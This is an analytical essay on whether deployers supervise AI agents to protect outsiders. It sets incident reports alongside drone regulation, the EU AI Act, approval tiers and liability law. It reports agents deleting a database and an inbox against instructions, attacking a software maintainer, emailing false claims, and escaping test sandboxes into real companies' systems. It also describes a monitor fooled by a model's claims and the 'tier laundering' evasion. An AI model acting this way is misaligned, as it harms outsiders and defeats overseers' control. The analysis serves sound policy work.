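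Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the agent's steps from the project's records. The agent filled in the address, subject and message over several short sessions, and no person reviewed the email before the agent sent it. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, also received one. He and another programmer, Dan Abramov, complained too, according to the project's summary, as quoted by the Linux news site It's FOSS.

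Adam Binksmith of Sage, who co-founded the project, replied that staff had now told the agents not to send unsolicited email. He thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time but accepted that people disliked them more than he had expected. He admitted that staff should probably have made the change earlier. In the autumn, the agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or made-up claims. Sage had described them in a blog post on November 21 and left the agents free to send more.

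The autumn emails were arguably worse than the thank-you notes, since a charity might act on a false claim. But few people received the autumn emails, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. We can't tell whether Sage acted in December because more strangers were affected or because those strangers were famous and angry.

Sage's next step is better evidence of concern for outsiders. Binksmith reports in *How the AI Village works* that by June 2026 agents had to request approval before contacting real people or posting on websites meant for humans. Staff approve a message only if they expect it to substantially benefit the recipient. Otherwise they leave the agents alone, sending one to four steering messages in a typical week. With more than 15 agents each running 20 hours a week, that is at most one message per 75 hours of agent work. Sage thus reserves its human attention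 for actions that affect outsiders, as the outsider-harm hypothesis predicts.

The rule has gaps. Agents can reply without approval to anyone who writes first, and they learn about the rule from their instructions, which an agent might lose or ignore, as Yue's did. Willison first thought that Sage should close the email accounts, but he realised that an agent with a web browser could open a new one elsewhere.

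### How the responses compare

| Case | Supervision at the time | Who bore the loss | Who complained | What changed | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database | Customer's written instructions | The customer, and Replit's reputation | The customer | Separate test and live databases | Rollout began within two days of his July 18 post |
| OpenClaw inbox | Owner had told the agent to ask first, and was watching | The owner | The owner | Owner stopped the agent; no known change to the software | During the deletion |
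| Matplotlib attack | A few words a day, no review of posts | The maintainer | The maintainer | A mild reprimand, then shutdown | Agent ran for six more days |
| AI Village emails | Staff rarely stepped in | The recipients | Several recipients | An instruction not to send unsolicited email, later an approval step | Instruction within days of Pike's complaint, but over a month after Sage's post on the autumn emails |

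The speed of the response alone doesn't separate the hypotheses well, because Sage acted about as quickly after Pike's complaint as Replit did after Lemkin's. The type of change differed more. Replit put live data out of the agent's reach, while Sage and the owner of MJ Rathbun at first only gave their agents new instructions. Written instructions had already failed to protect Lemkin's database, and they failed again in Yue's case two months after Sage relied on them.

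There is an innocent explanation for this difference. A developer can do useful work on a copy of a database, but there is no such substitute for the people an agent emails. An agent meant to contribute to other people's software has to contact them. Requiring human approval is the obvious safeguard, but someone then has to spend time on every message.

Outsiders can also impose supervision. Scientific Python, a community of research software projects, offers a template policy that bars fully autonomous agents from opening issues or proposing code and requires contributors to answer reviewers personally. Maintainers can close contributions that break the policy. Doing so saves them some work, but the deployer loses almost nothing. Matplotlib already had a similar rule, and the agent attacked Shambaugh because he enforced it.

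### Intrusions during security tests

AI companies' own tests have exposed outsiders to more serious harm. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and found similar cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also entered another company's systems during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Meta and Google confirmed the incidents.

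Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents involving Claude models. All happened in exercises where the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside partner that built the exercises. In total, seven test runs reached real organisations, and each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

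No person stopped any of these runs. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but for most it only ran automated checks on a sample of the records afterwards. It had also switched off the safeguards against hacking that its released products have, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until July.

Checking a sample of runs was unlikely to reveal the intrusions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, of which six, or about one in 23,500, had led to an intrusion. If staff had picked 1,000 of those runs at random and read them in full, they would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six.

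The people exposed had no connection to the tests. One company shared its name with a fictional target, and a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's real data. In another incident, harmful software released by a model ran on 15 outside systems, including one belonging to a security company. Anthropic tried to notify three organisations in July. It had reached two of them when it published its report, and neither had noticed anything.

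Anthropic responded quickly once it knew. It began the search on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, identified three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on July 27. No victim had complained, so this is the best example here of a deployer tightening supervision to protect outsiders before anyone demanded it. But Anthropic also had its own reputation to protect. OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier had made such incidents front-page news, and Anthropic, which sells its models partly on their safety, would have looked far worse if someone else had found the intrusions first.

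Anthropic was slow to discover the incidents. The earliest of the three dates from April. Anthropic's first search missed a set of records, and in August it found the fourth incident there, which had happened in January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began in early April. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, cut the number of accounts that could reach its models or customer data, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic says the drive did not cover its tests, especially those run with outside partners. The tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems, so a mistake there put other organisations at risk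 but not Anthropic's own data.

This pattern is what the own-stake hypothesis predicts, but it doesn't prove selfishness. Anthropic says that a test containing only fictional companies can look harmless, and staff who believed the environment was sealed had no reason to think about outsiders. The security drive also protected other people, since thieves could use a stolen model to attack anyone. Still, a danger to your own network is much easier to imagine than a danger to a company you have never heard of, and that may be a more common reason for neglecting outsiders than indifference.

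The changes that followed do protect outsiders directly. If a model tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, software now blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside partners must check that the environment is sealed, tell the model which systems it may access, and monitor each run live. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, which delayed its work. METR, an independent evaluator, is investigating with access to records and staff.

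Some of this supervision may be weaker than it sounds. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the three main incidents, the live ones caught them reliably. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed one, because the model kept asserting that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in July, when it accepted the models' stated beliefs and blamed the incidents mainly on faulty set-up. In September it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that the targets were real.

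### Deployers that neglect themselves

Some deployers are careless with their own property too. Lemkin had started to lose trust in Replit's agent before the deletion, but he kept using it on data he cared about. Huang also writes that Amazon set a target for engineers to use its AI coding tool in at least 80% of their weekly work. Weeks later, the tool deleted and recreated part of Amazon's cloud service, causing a 13-hour outage. Huang's essay relies on other people's reports, and one outage doesn't establish a pattern. But if a company measures how much its staff use a tool and not how well they check it, they will probably use it a lot without checking it much.

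These cases weaken the assumption that deployers supervise agents well when they have something to lose themselves. Lemkin and Yue both tried to protect their data, but the methods they chose didn't work. None of these cases is as clear as that of Knight Capital, which lost millions to a software error and then failed to look for similar faults elsewhere.

### Victims without an audience

Five or six incidents are too few to generalize from, and we know about them because of who was involved. Lemkin had a following among software founders, and Pike is famous among programmers. Yue's post got nearly 10 million views, largely because of her job. Shambaugh was less well known, but he understood immediately that he was dealing with an agent and spent hours that day writing a reply. He expects the next thousand victims to be less prepared.

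Harm to outsiders is also more likely to stay hidden than harm to the deployer. A deployer whose inbox is disappearing can see it happen. The invented engineering firm might never hear of the stranger it got fired, and the stranger might never learn why. Even companies with security staff didn't notice that Claude had been in their systems. A collection of public incidents will therefore include most of the dramatic losses to deployers but an unknown share of the harm to outsiders. The outsiders who appear are those who could make themselves heard, so the collection probably makes deployers look more responsive to outsiders than they are.

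Publicity also makes the two hypotheses harder to tell apart. Once Pike's complaint had spread, Sage's reputation was at stake, so both hypotheses predicted that it would act. Sometimes people blame the model's developer instead of the deployer. The email to Pike carried the name of the model, Claude Opus 4.5, and Willison saw several people direct their anger at Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment.

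Private complaints would make a much better test. If a deployer gets an email from someone who has no following, can't sue and doesn't threaten to post about it, the deployer loses nothing by ignoring it. Researchers could ask deployers when they received such complaints and when any changes followed, then compare those delays with the delays after the deployers' own losses. Sage would be a good place to start, because it has given researchers more than a year of its agents' records, including the weeks before anyone famous complained.

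## Written rules that set supervision by who could be hurt

Sage chose to have staff read its agents' messages to strangers, and it could stop at any time. A regulator can require such a check and base it on the people at risk, regardless of what the deployer could lose. Europe's rules for civil drones do this with numbers, while rules for AI agents mostly use words such as "risk" and "stakes", which leave much more to the deployer's judgment.

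### How Europe grades a drone flight

European drone operators need an authorisation for flights too risky for the lightly regulated "open" category but not risky enough to require full aircraft certification. Many get it by working through the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, includes the current version, 2.5, in its guidance, *AMC and GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

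SORA starts from a target of fewer than one death per million flight hours among uninvolved people on the ground. Its developers chose the figure so that drones would be no more dangerous to third parties than crewed aircraft. The target excludes people who take part in a flight and have knowingly accepted its risks.

The operator describes the flight, then looks up its ground risk class, which depends on the drone's largest dimension, its top speed and the number of people per square kilometre below. If the route crosses both fields and a village, the village's density applies to the whole flight. The operator can then deduct points for precautions, such as a parachute or people who watch the ground.

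The next step is to assign an air risk class from a to d, based on how likely the drone is to meet a crewed aircraft. The two classes together give a level from I to VI, called the SAIL (specific assurance and integrity level). The SAIL determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives (including crew training, crew fitness and tested procedures) and what proof is required. EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) explains that the operator need only declare that it meets a "low" requirement, while the authority or a third party must verify a "high" one before the operator may fly.

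In most of the table, the ground risk class rises by one point when the population density rises tenfold, because a crash then kills ten times as many people on average. If a falling drone kills everyone within an area of 10 square metres, a crash kills 0.00005 people on average where 5 people live per square kilometre. The drone could then crash once every 50 hours and still meet the target. Where 50,000 people live per square kilometre, a crash kills 0.5 people on average, so the drone could crash only once every 500,000 hours.

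### The same drone over farmland and over a city

The table shows the effect of the people below a delivery drone that is 1.5 metres across and can fly at 30 metres per second, assuming air risk class b in both places and no deductions.

| | Large farms | Dense city centre |
|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre | Fewer than 5 | Up to 50,000 |
| Ground risk class | 3 | 7 |
| SAIL | II | VI |
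| Crew training | Low | High |
| Operating procedures | Medium | High |
| Objectives that need no proof | 6 of 17 | None |
| Evidence that the design is safe | Mostly the designer's declarations | Type certificate from EASA |

Over the city, all 17 requirements are "high". The operator can lower them by making a crash less deadly. If the drone is too light to break through a roof and most people are indoors, the ground risk class falls to 6. A parachute with the strongest level of proof would lower the class by another two points, which would bring the SAIL down to III and the training requirement to "medium". But the air over a city may also be busier, and if its air risk class were c, the SAIL couldn't fall below IV.

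The drone's price does not affect its ground risk class. A $3,000 drone and a $60,000 drone with the same dimensions and top speed get the same class. If the operator clears the ground of outsiders, the class falls to 1, even though a crash there would still destroy the expensive drone. The regulation behind SORA also leaves price out of its minimum criteria for ground risk. *Rules for conducting an operational risk assessment*, in the version that Britain kept after leaving the EU, lists those criteria as population density, crowds, the aircraft's dimensions and whether the pilot can see it.

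SORA also constrains operators that could never pay for the harm they might do. An operator needs the authorisation before it flies, so the requirements would be the same even if λ, the share of the harm it expects to pay for, were zero.

However, SORA only partly controls supervision. It sets requirements for the crew's training and fitness but does not set a number of drones per pilot, and EASA accepts that the pilot of a highly automated drone may be unable to intervene. SORA gives direct credit for human attention in two cases. Watching the ground can lower the ground risk class by one point, and keeping the drone in sight of a pilot or observer can lower the air risk class by one step.

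SORA also counts only deaths. It excludes privacy, liability and insurance, and leaves damage to critical infrastructure to a separate assessment. National authorities may also consider privacy or financial loss, but filming people inside their homes doesn't change a drone's SAIL. The target is set per flight hour, so a company whose fleet flew a million hours a year could kill nearly one bystander a year and still meet it.

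### The American proposal

The US is close to adopting a similar rule. Companies that want to fly drones beyond the operator's sight currently rely on individual waivers and exemptions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a general rule, Part 108, on August 7, 2025. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version had been under White House review since July 10, 2026, and that the FAA had not issued it by December 3, four days before its legal deadline. The details below come from the proposal, so the final rule may differ.

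The FAA would use the LandScan USA dataset to divide the country into five categories by population density (Nilsson, 2025, *The BVLOS Rulemaking*). According to *FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS*, a summary by the law firm Pillsbury, an operator with a simple permit could fly only over the three least crowded categories and would need an operating certificate for the other two. Nobody could fly over a large open-air gathering such as a concert.

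The FAA would issue permits quickly but examine certificate applications thoroughly. Certificate holders would also need a training programme, a formal safety management system and, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), validation tests. The permit limits depend on both the danger of the aircraft and the number of people below. Under a permit, a company could test a 1,320-pound drone only over areas in the least populated category, while a hobbyist could fly a 55-pound drone over Category 3 areas.

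Fleet size matters too, because an operator that exceeded the fleet limit for its permit would need a certificate. A larger fleet can hurt more people even if each drone is as safe as before, a risk that SORA's hourly target leaves out and this limit partly addresses. As in SORA, price is not one of the thresholds.

The proposal is less specific about the number of drones per supervisor. Each operator would appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety, and "flight coordinators" as needed to oversee the aircraft directly. Crowell's *Landmark proposed rule may open American skies to expanded commercial drone deployments* notes that neither would need a pilot's certificate. The FAA would judge plans to fly several drones at once case by case (Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*), and Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*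 reports that one supervisor could oversee a whole fleet in some circumstances. Population density would thus affect training and official scrutiny more clearly than the number of drones per supervisor.

The FAA's reason for this, quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA drone rules Part 108 explained* (2025), is that the industry relies on "technology rather than human interaction or intervention to ensure safe flight". If that is right, a fixed number of supervisors would raise wage costs without adding much safety, as it might for Waymo's cars.

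One provision would shift some of the precautions onto outsiders. Crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to Part 108 drones in some places, but would keep priority near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The pilot of an old aeroplane might therefore have to buy a transmitter or look out for drones, although the drone company created the risk. The FAA reopened public comment on this provision in January 2026.

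### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Regulators cannot count how many people an AI agent might hurt, so the EU's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. Its human oversight rule, Article 14, applies only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk.

Article 14 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and Article 14 says oversight should prevent or minimise harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer's financial losses are not on that list, so a company's lost test results would not count unless losing them also hurt somebody. The Act gives the deployer's staff and customers the same protection as outsiders, unlike SORA, which singles out outsiders.

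Oversight also depends on the other two factors, autonomy and context. People need a quicker way to stop a system that acts by itself than one that only makes suggestions. Context matters because the same mistake can be easier to correct in one setting than in another. A university can reconsider an application that software wrongly rejected, but if software ranks an emergency call too low, the patient may not have time to wait for someone to review the ranking.

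The provider must design the system so that supervisors can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Article 14 requires a specific number of people in only one case. Two people must separately confirm an identification by a remote biometric system, such as face recognition, before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

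Unlike SORA, the Act has no table that converts risk into oversight. Two providers could study the same risk and reach different conclusions about how much oversight it needs, and for most of the listed purposes the provider assesses its own compliance. The rule is flexible as a result, but an inspector would struggle to show that a provider has done too little.

Article 14 does not apply yet either. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to the listed purposes and the later one to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. Until then, we can't observe whether the article changes how closely anyone supervises an AI system.

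### Agents outside the high-risk list

Most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but *Regulating AI Agents* points out that this doesn't make them high-risk. An agent is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its purpose falls within one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and emergency calls, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Even in these areas, a system that performs only a narrow or preparatory task can be exempt, unless it profiles people.

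The list therefore leaves out many common jobs for agents, such as writing software, managing a calendar, buying office supplies, answering customers' questions and posting on social media. It also leaves out share trading, and the Act doesn't apply to purely military systems at all. The four agents in the table of incidents deleted a database, deleted an inbox, attacked a volunteer and sent unwanted emails, but none of them seems to have had a high-risk purpose.

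Article 14 would probably not apply to the invented engineering firm's accusations either. The employment category covers software that helps an employer hire, monitor or dismiss staff. If the stranger's employer used an agent to evaluate the stranger's conduct, Article 14 could apply. An agent that another company uses to email accusations to that employer can also get the stranger dismissed, but it is not the employer's tool. Data protection and defamation law might still help the stranger, though neither would require anyone to read the email before the agent sent it.

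A deployer can also move a general-purpose agent into the high-risk category by changing its purpose. A personnel manager who uses an AI office assistant to rank job applicants may give the company a provider's duties. This closes a loophole, but only if someone notices the change. *Regulating AI Agents* makes the related criticism that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, although agents choose their own steps and adapt as they work.

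### Singapore's factors for AI agents

In January 2026, Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, published a broader set of guidelines, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework is voluntary, covers agents whatever their purpose, and gives factors for judging each one.

Some of these factors affect how bad a mistake would be, including how much error the type of work can tolerate, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. Others, such as the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task, affect how likely a mistake is. The organisation then limits what the agent can reach and decides where a person must approve its actions. Suggested checkpoints include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions such as payments, and behaviour unusual for that agent.

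These factors would cover both of the invented firm's tasks, an improvement on the Act, which probably covers neither. But like NIST's guidance, they don't separate the firm's interests from the stranger's, so the engineer can't use them to decide which task to check first.

### Approval by action

An agent may read a hundred documents and send one email, and only the email could hurt anyone. Several proposals therefore set approval requirements separately for each action. *Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) sorts actions into four tiers by their stakes and how hard they are to reverse.

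| Tier | Type of action | Supervision | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low stakes, reversible | Keep a log and audit it periodically | Reading a document |
| 2 | Medium stakes | Notify the user, who can revoke the action | Creating a calendar event |
| 3 | High stakes or hard to reverse | A person approves first | Making a payment above a threshold |
| 4 | Catastrophic or irreversible | Forbid it, or require several people to authorise it | Changing the agent's own oversight settings |

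Bahidika's fourth tier includes "actions affecting third parties without their consent", which would stop the accusations. However, the second tier includes "non-critical" emails, and the third includes messages sent on the user's behalf. A firm that treated its accusations as routine correspondence could put them in the second tier, where the engineer would get a notification after the agent had acted, when the employer might already have read the email.

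The way deployers measure stakes causes a similar problem. Bahidika suggests three measures (the money at risk, the number of third parties affected and the exposure to regulators) and lets each deployer choose, as long as it documents the choice. Money at risk and exposure to regulators could both reflect only the deployer's own losses. A stricter rule could require one score for the deployer's losses and another for harm to outsiders, and let the deployer adjust only the first. The higher score would then decide the tier, so an action that risked little of the deployer's money but could ruin an outsider would still need approval.

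### The test on 177 incidents

Bahidika tried out the tiers on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of 1,449 reported incidents. Researchers had already classified 214 of them under a detailed scheme, and 177 of those had enough information about the system's autonomy and the harm. The tiers came out as follows:

- 121 incidents in the first tier
- 9 in the second
- 6 in the third
- 41 in the fourth, all of which involved actual physical or other tangible harm

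In 26 of those 41, the system had medium or high autonomy. Bahidika concludes that forbidding the action, or requiring several people to authorise it, would most plausibly have prevented or reduced the harm in these cases.

This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the tiers in the test depend on the harm that actually happened. Every incident with tangible harm went into the fourth tier by definition. A deployer has to choose the tier before the agent acts, without knowing the outcome. The test also replaced reversibility, which is half of the original scheme, with autonomy, so it didn't really test the tiers Bahidika proposes.

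The scoring table puts the other 15 serious incidents in the fourth tier, but the analysis of what the tiers would have prevented puts them in the second, where the user only receives a notification. Bahidika defines low autonomy as a person approving each consequential action. If that description fits these incidents, the harm happened even though people were already supervising more closely than the second tier requires.

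Bahidika acknowledges several other limits. One person did the analysis, the scheme was tested on the same incidents that motivated it, and the researchers who classified those incidents agreed only moderately on some questions. The database also contains no ordinary successes, so the test can't measure how many harmless actions the fourth tier would have blocked. In a fairer test, people would assign tiers using only a description of each planned action, and the sample would include thousands of actions that went well.

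### Forecasting harm by software

The harm from an email is much harder to predict than where a drone will fall. SORA can assess the risk to people on the ground from a population map and the size of the aircraft. The harm from an emailed accusation against a stranger depends on whether it is true, who reads it and whether the stranger's employer is inclined to believe it. A regulator that tried to score every email by its likely harm would often be wrong.

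But SORA's estimates are also rough. *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, an article by the consultancy Egis, describes how a more detailed map can make an area look more crowded and raise the SAIL needlessly, because the operator must use the densest square. Conversely, EASA warns that census-based maps can show a shopping district as nearly empty. The method still works tolerably because each class covers a tenfold range of population density, so the estimate only needs to be the right order of magnitude.

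Rules for agents could be equally rough. The invented firm can't predict which accusation will get someone fired, but it knows that it has built an agent to accuse strangers. It also knows in advance whether the agent contacts people outside the organisation, how many it can reach and whether its messages concern named individuals. Rules based on these facts would miss unexpected harm, such as the attack on Shambaugh by an agent whose job was to write code, though they would have covered that agent's ability to publish posts about anyone.

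### Harmless steps that add up

A rule applied to one action at a time can miss the harm done by a series of actions. Bahidika calls this "tier laundering" and gives the example of an agent that reads a file of passwords and then sends 25 small messages to an outside server. Reading a file is usually a first-tier action and sending a small message is at most a second-tier one, so the agent can leak the passwords without needing anyone's approval.

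Bahidika proposes keeping running totals of sensitive files read, changes made and outside contacts. When a total passes a limit, or the recent actions match a known harmful pattern, the next action moves to a higher tier. Similarly, a budget for the whole task makes the agent stop and get new authorisation after a set number of actions. Neither method requires a prediction about any single step. However, Bahidika has not tested the detector, and an agent could stay below the limits by working slowly.

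A firm's totals also can't show harm that many deployers cause together. If a thousand firms each let an agent send ten questions to the same small charity, no firm's total looks alarming, but the charity receives 10,000 messages. Only the charity, or a company that supplies many of the agents, could see the problem.

### Approvals that nobody reads

Research on approval fatigue suggests that people who are required to approve actions can click without paying attention. Article 14 adds a second reviewer for biometric identification, but two reviewers could still miss most dangerous actions. If each reviewer stops 13.6% of them, the rate among Anthropic's paid testers, two independent reviewers would stop about 25%. The real figure could be lower, because each may rely on the other to read carefully.

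Bahidika recommends showing the reviewer the proposed action, its likely consequences and a clear option to refuse. That should help, but a regulator would still need to know whether it had worked. SORA usefully grades each safety measure on both how much it reduces risk and how good the evidence for that is, and the lower grade counts, so an approval step with no evidence that reviewers catch mistakes would earn only a "low" grade.

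### The cost of checking harmless actions

False alarms can make a sensible rule expensive. Suppose agents take a million actions, 100 of which would seriously harm an outsider. A rule flags 90 of those, along with 5% of the harmless ones, so reviewers receive about 50,000 requests. If each review takes a minute and costs a dollar, society pays about $560 for every harmful action that reaches a reviewer. If reviewers stop only 13.6% of the harmful actions they see, the cost rises to about $4,100 per harm prevented. That is worth paying to spare an outsider a $10,000 loss, but far too much to prevent a $500 nuisance.

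If the rule were better targeted and flagged 1% of harmless actions instead of 5%, the cost per harm prevented would fall to about $820, even if reviewers were just as inattentive. Drone regulators also try to save effort by targeting their requirements. A slow drone that weighs 250 grams or less is in SORA's lowest ground risk class even over a city, unless it flies over a crowd. EASA also removed detailed cybersecurity requirements from the European version of SORA because it considered them disproportionate.

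In its study of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would slow agents down without necessarily making them safer. It would prefer regulators to focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and benefits when customers face fewer interruptions, but its testers' poor results support the argument, as does Uber's fatal crash, which happened with a supervisor in the car.

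The word "effectively" means little without a test. A regulator could require a result without prescribing a form of approval. For instance, it could plant false accusations among an agent's drafts and require the deployer to stop nine out of ten. The deployer could use human reviewers, software or both, whichever met the target most cheaply. The regulator would have the harder job of writing false accusations that resemble the mistakes real agents make.

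## Proposals to make deployers pay for harm to others

A legislature that doesn't want to write tests or count reviewers could leave supervision to deployers and make them pay for more of the harm their agents do. In the accident model, this means raising λ, the share of the harm to outsiders that the deployer expects to pay for. If λ for the accusation email rose from 5% to 50%, a selfish deployer would increase its review from 2.2 minutes to 6.5, most of the way to the 7.8 minutes that would be best for society. The government wouldn't need to know how long an accusation takes to check. But victims might fail to find the deployer, prove their case or collect the money.

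### How a court could judge careless supervision

In the famous American negligence case *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank after its attendant had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner was at fault if keeping someone aboard would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. The court decided that someone should have been aboard during working hours.

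Hand's test is close to the comparison in the accident model. After 2.2 minutes of review, another minute would cost the invented engineering firm $1 and prevent about $13 of expected loss, so a court that knew these figures would find the firm negligent. Real courts won't know them, so they would probably look at the vendor's instructions, earlier warnings, what similar firms do and the agent's logs.

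Common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tug owners liable for lacking working radios, even though most of the industry did without them. A firm therefore couldn't excuse unread approvals just by showing that reviewers at other firms don't read them either. If its logs showed 400 approvals in an hour, or nine seconds each, a victim would have a good argument. But the firm could make reviewers keep every prompt open for a minute, which would improve its logs without ensuring that anyone read the prompts.

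In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) tested whether liability changes medical care when the danger stays the same. They used a rule that barred active-duty members of the US armed forces from suing over negligent treatment in military hospitals, while their families could sue. They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Liability affected how doctors acted, as the own-stake hypothesis predicts, but the effect was small and the extra care seems to have achieved little. The effect on deployers could be larger, because the government pays the damages in military cases and doctors have professional duties to their patients that a deployer doesn't have to strangers.

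Under strict liability, the victim would only have to show that the agent caused the harm, and the court wouldn't have to judge the supervision. The deployer could choose the cheapest of human review, a software filter and not running the agent. Unlike a negligence rule, strict liability would also give the deployer a reason to send fewer emails. The law would still have to define harm, because a true accusation can also cost someone a job, and few people would want the deployer to pay for that.

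### The person who takes the blame

Negligence law gives everyone a reason to look for a careless person, and they can find a name in an approval log. Data & Society's concern about "liability sponges" is less serious for damages, because an employer usually has to pay for its employees' carelessness at work, but employees face criminal charges and dismissal themselves. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The operator had been inattentive, but Uber had removed a safeguard against inattention when it cut staffing.

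If blame falls mainly on the reviewer, the deployer saves money by employing someone to click "approve" and has little reason to make proper review possible. A court could reduce this problem by asking whether the reviewer had enough time, information and authority to prevent the harm, and finding the deployer itself negligent if not. Strict liability would also help, since the deployer couldn't reduce what it owed by blaming a careless reviewer.

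### The law in December 2026

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have made it easier to hold deployers liable for poor supervision. If a victim showed that the deployer of a high-risk system had not monitored it as the instructions required, the court could have presumed, under certain conditions, that this failure led to the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability rules after recent incidents with AI agents. For now, a victim who sues a deployer for negligence generally has to rely on national law and prove both that the deployer was at fault and that the fault caused the harm.

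The EU kept its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for defects even if they were careful, and courts can presume a defect when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. But the directive mainly covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. It usually wouldn't cover a stranger's lost salary or the engineering firm's test results, which are professional data. A deployer is liable as a manufacturer only in special cases, such as when it substantially modifies the product. The directive will therefore do little to raise most deployers' λ.

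American proposals also concentrate on developers. Two Democrats and a Republican have proposed the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Congress hasn't passed it, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law.

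The attack on Scott Shambaugh would probably count as "unintended" if the agent's owner was telling the truth about not ordering it. The invented accusations might not, because the engineering firm built its agent to send accusations. A court would have to decide whether a false accusation is unintended when the deployer wanted only true ones.

Other proposals in Congress would go further. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties are pushing to make both users and makers of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. Of these proposals, only the senators' clearly puts pressure on deployers.

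Developer liability could even reduce human supervision. In the model by De Chiara, Manna and Singh, an operator that can pass damages to the developer may stop checking altogether. The developer could respond by building in approval steps, refusing dangerous uses or requiring customers to supervise their agents. It has more money than most deployers, and one improvement protects everyone its customers might harm. Outsiders could therefore be better off with less human review, as long as the developer can recognise the danger. It would have more trouble recognising a false accusation if only the deployer can check the facts.

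### Several vendors and one victim

The accusation agent might use one company's model, a second company's agent software and a third company's email service. The stranger would see only the sender's name. If the email was false because the software had mixed up two people with the same surname, the stranger might need records from all three companies and the deployer to show whose mistake it was.

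Contracts determine who ends up bearing the loss. Software vendors often limit what they owe a customer to about a year's fees. Suppose the engineering firm pays $3,000 a year for its agent and a court orders the firm to pay the stranger $200,000. Under such a cap, the firm could recover only $3,000 from the vendor. The firm therefore has a strong reason to read the emails, but the vendor has very little reason to fix the software. If the firm has only $20,000, the stranger loses most of the award unless they can sue the vendor directly. The cap wouldn't limit that claim, because the stranger never signed the contract.

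A model bill for US states by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses. Developers, distributors and deployers could be jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the whole award from any of them. The liable parties would then divide it according to how much each contributed to the harm. Courts would consider a model's human control mechanisms when deciding whether it was defective, which would give developers a reason to provide a working stop button.

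A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute covers catastrophic harm. It would make frontier developers strictly liable, which would make compensation much simpler because victims could recover from the developer without proving "negligence, defect, or absence of human control". Victims could still sue deployers for negligence, but the bill would exempt deployers from the new liability and so give them no additional reason to supervise the agents that could do the most damage.

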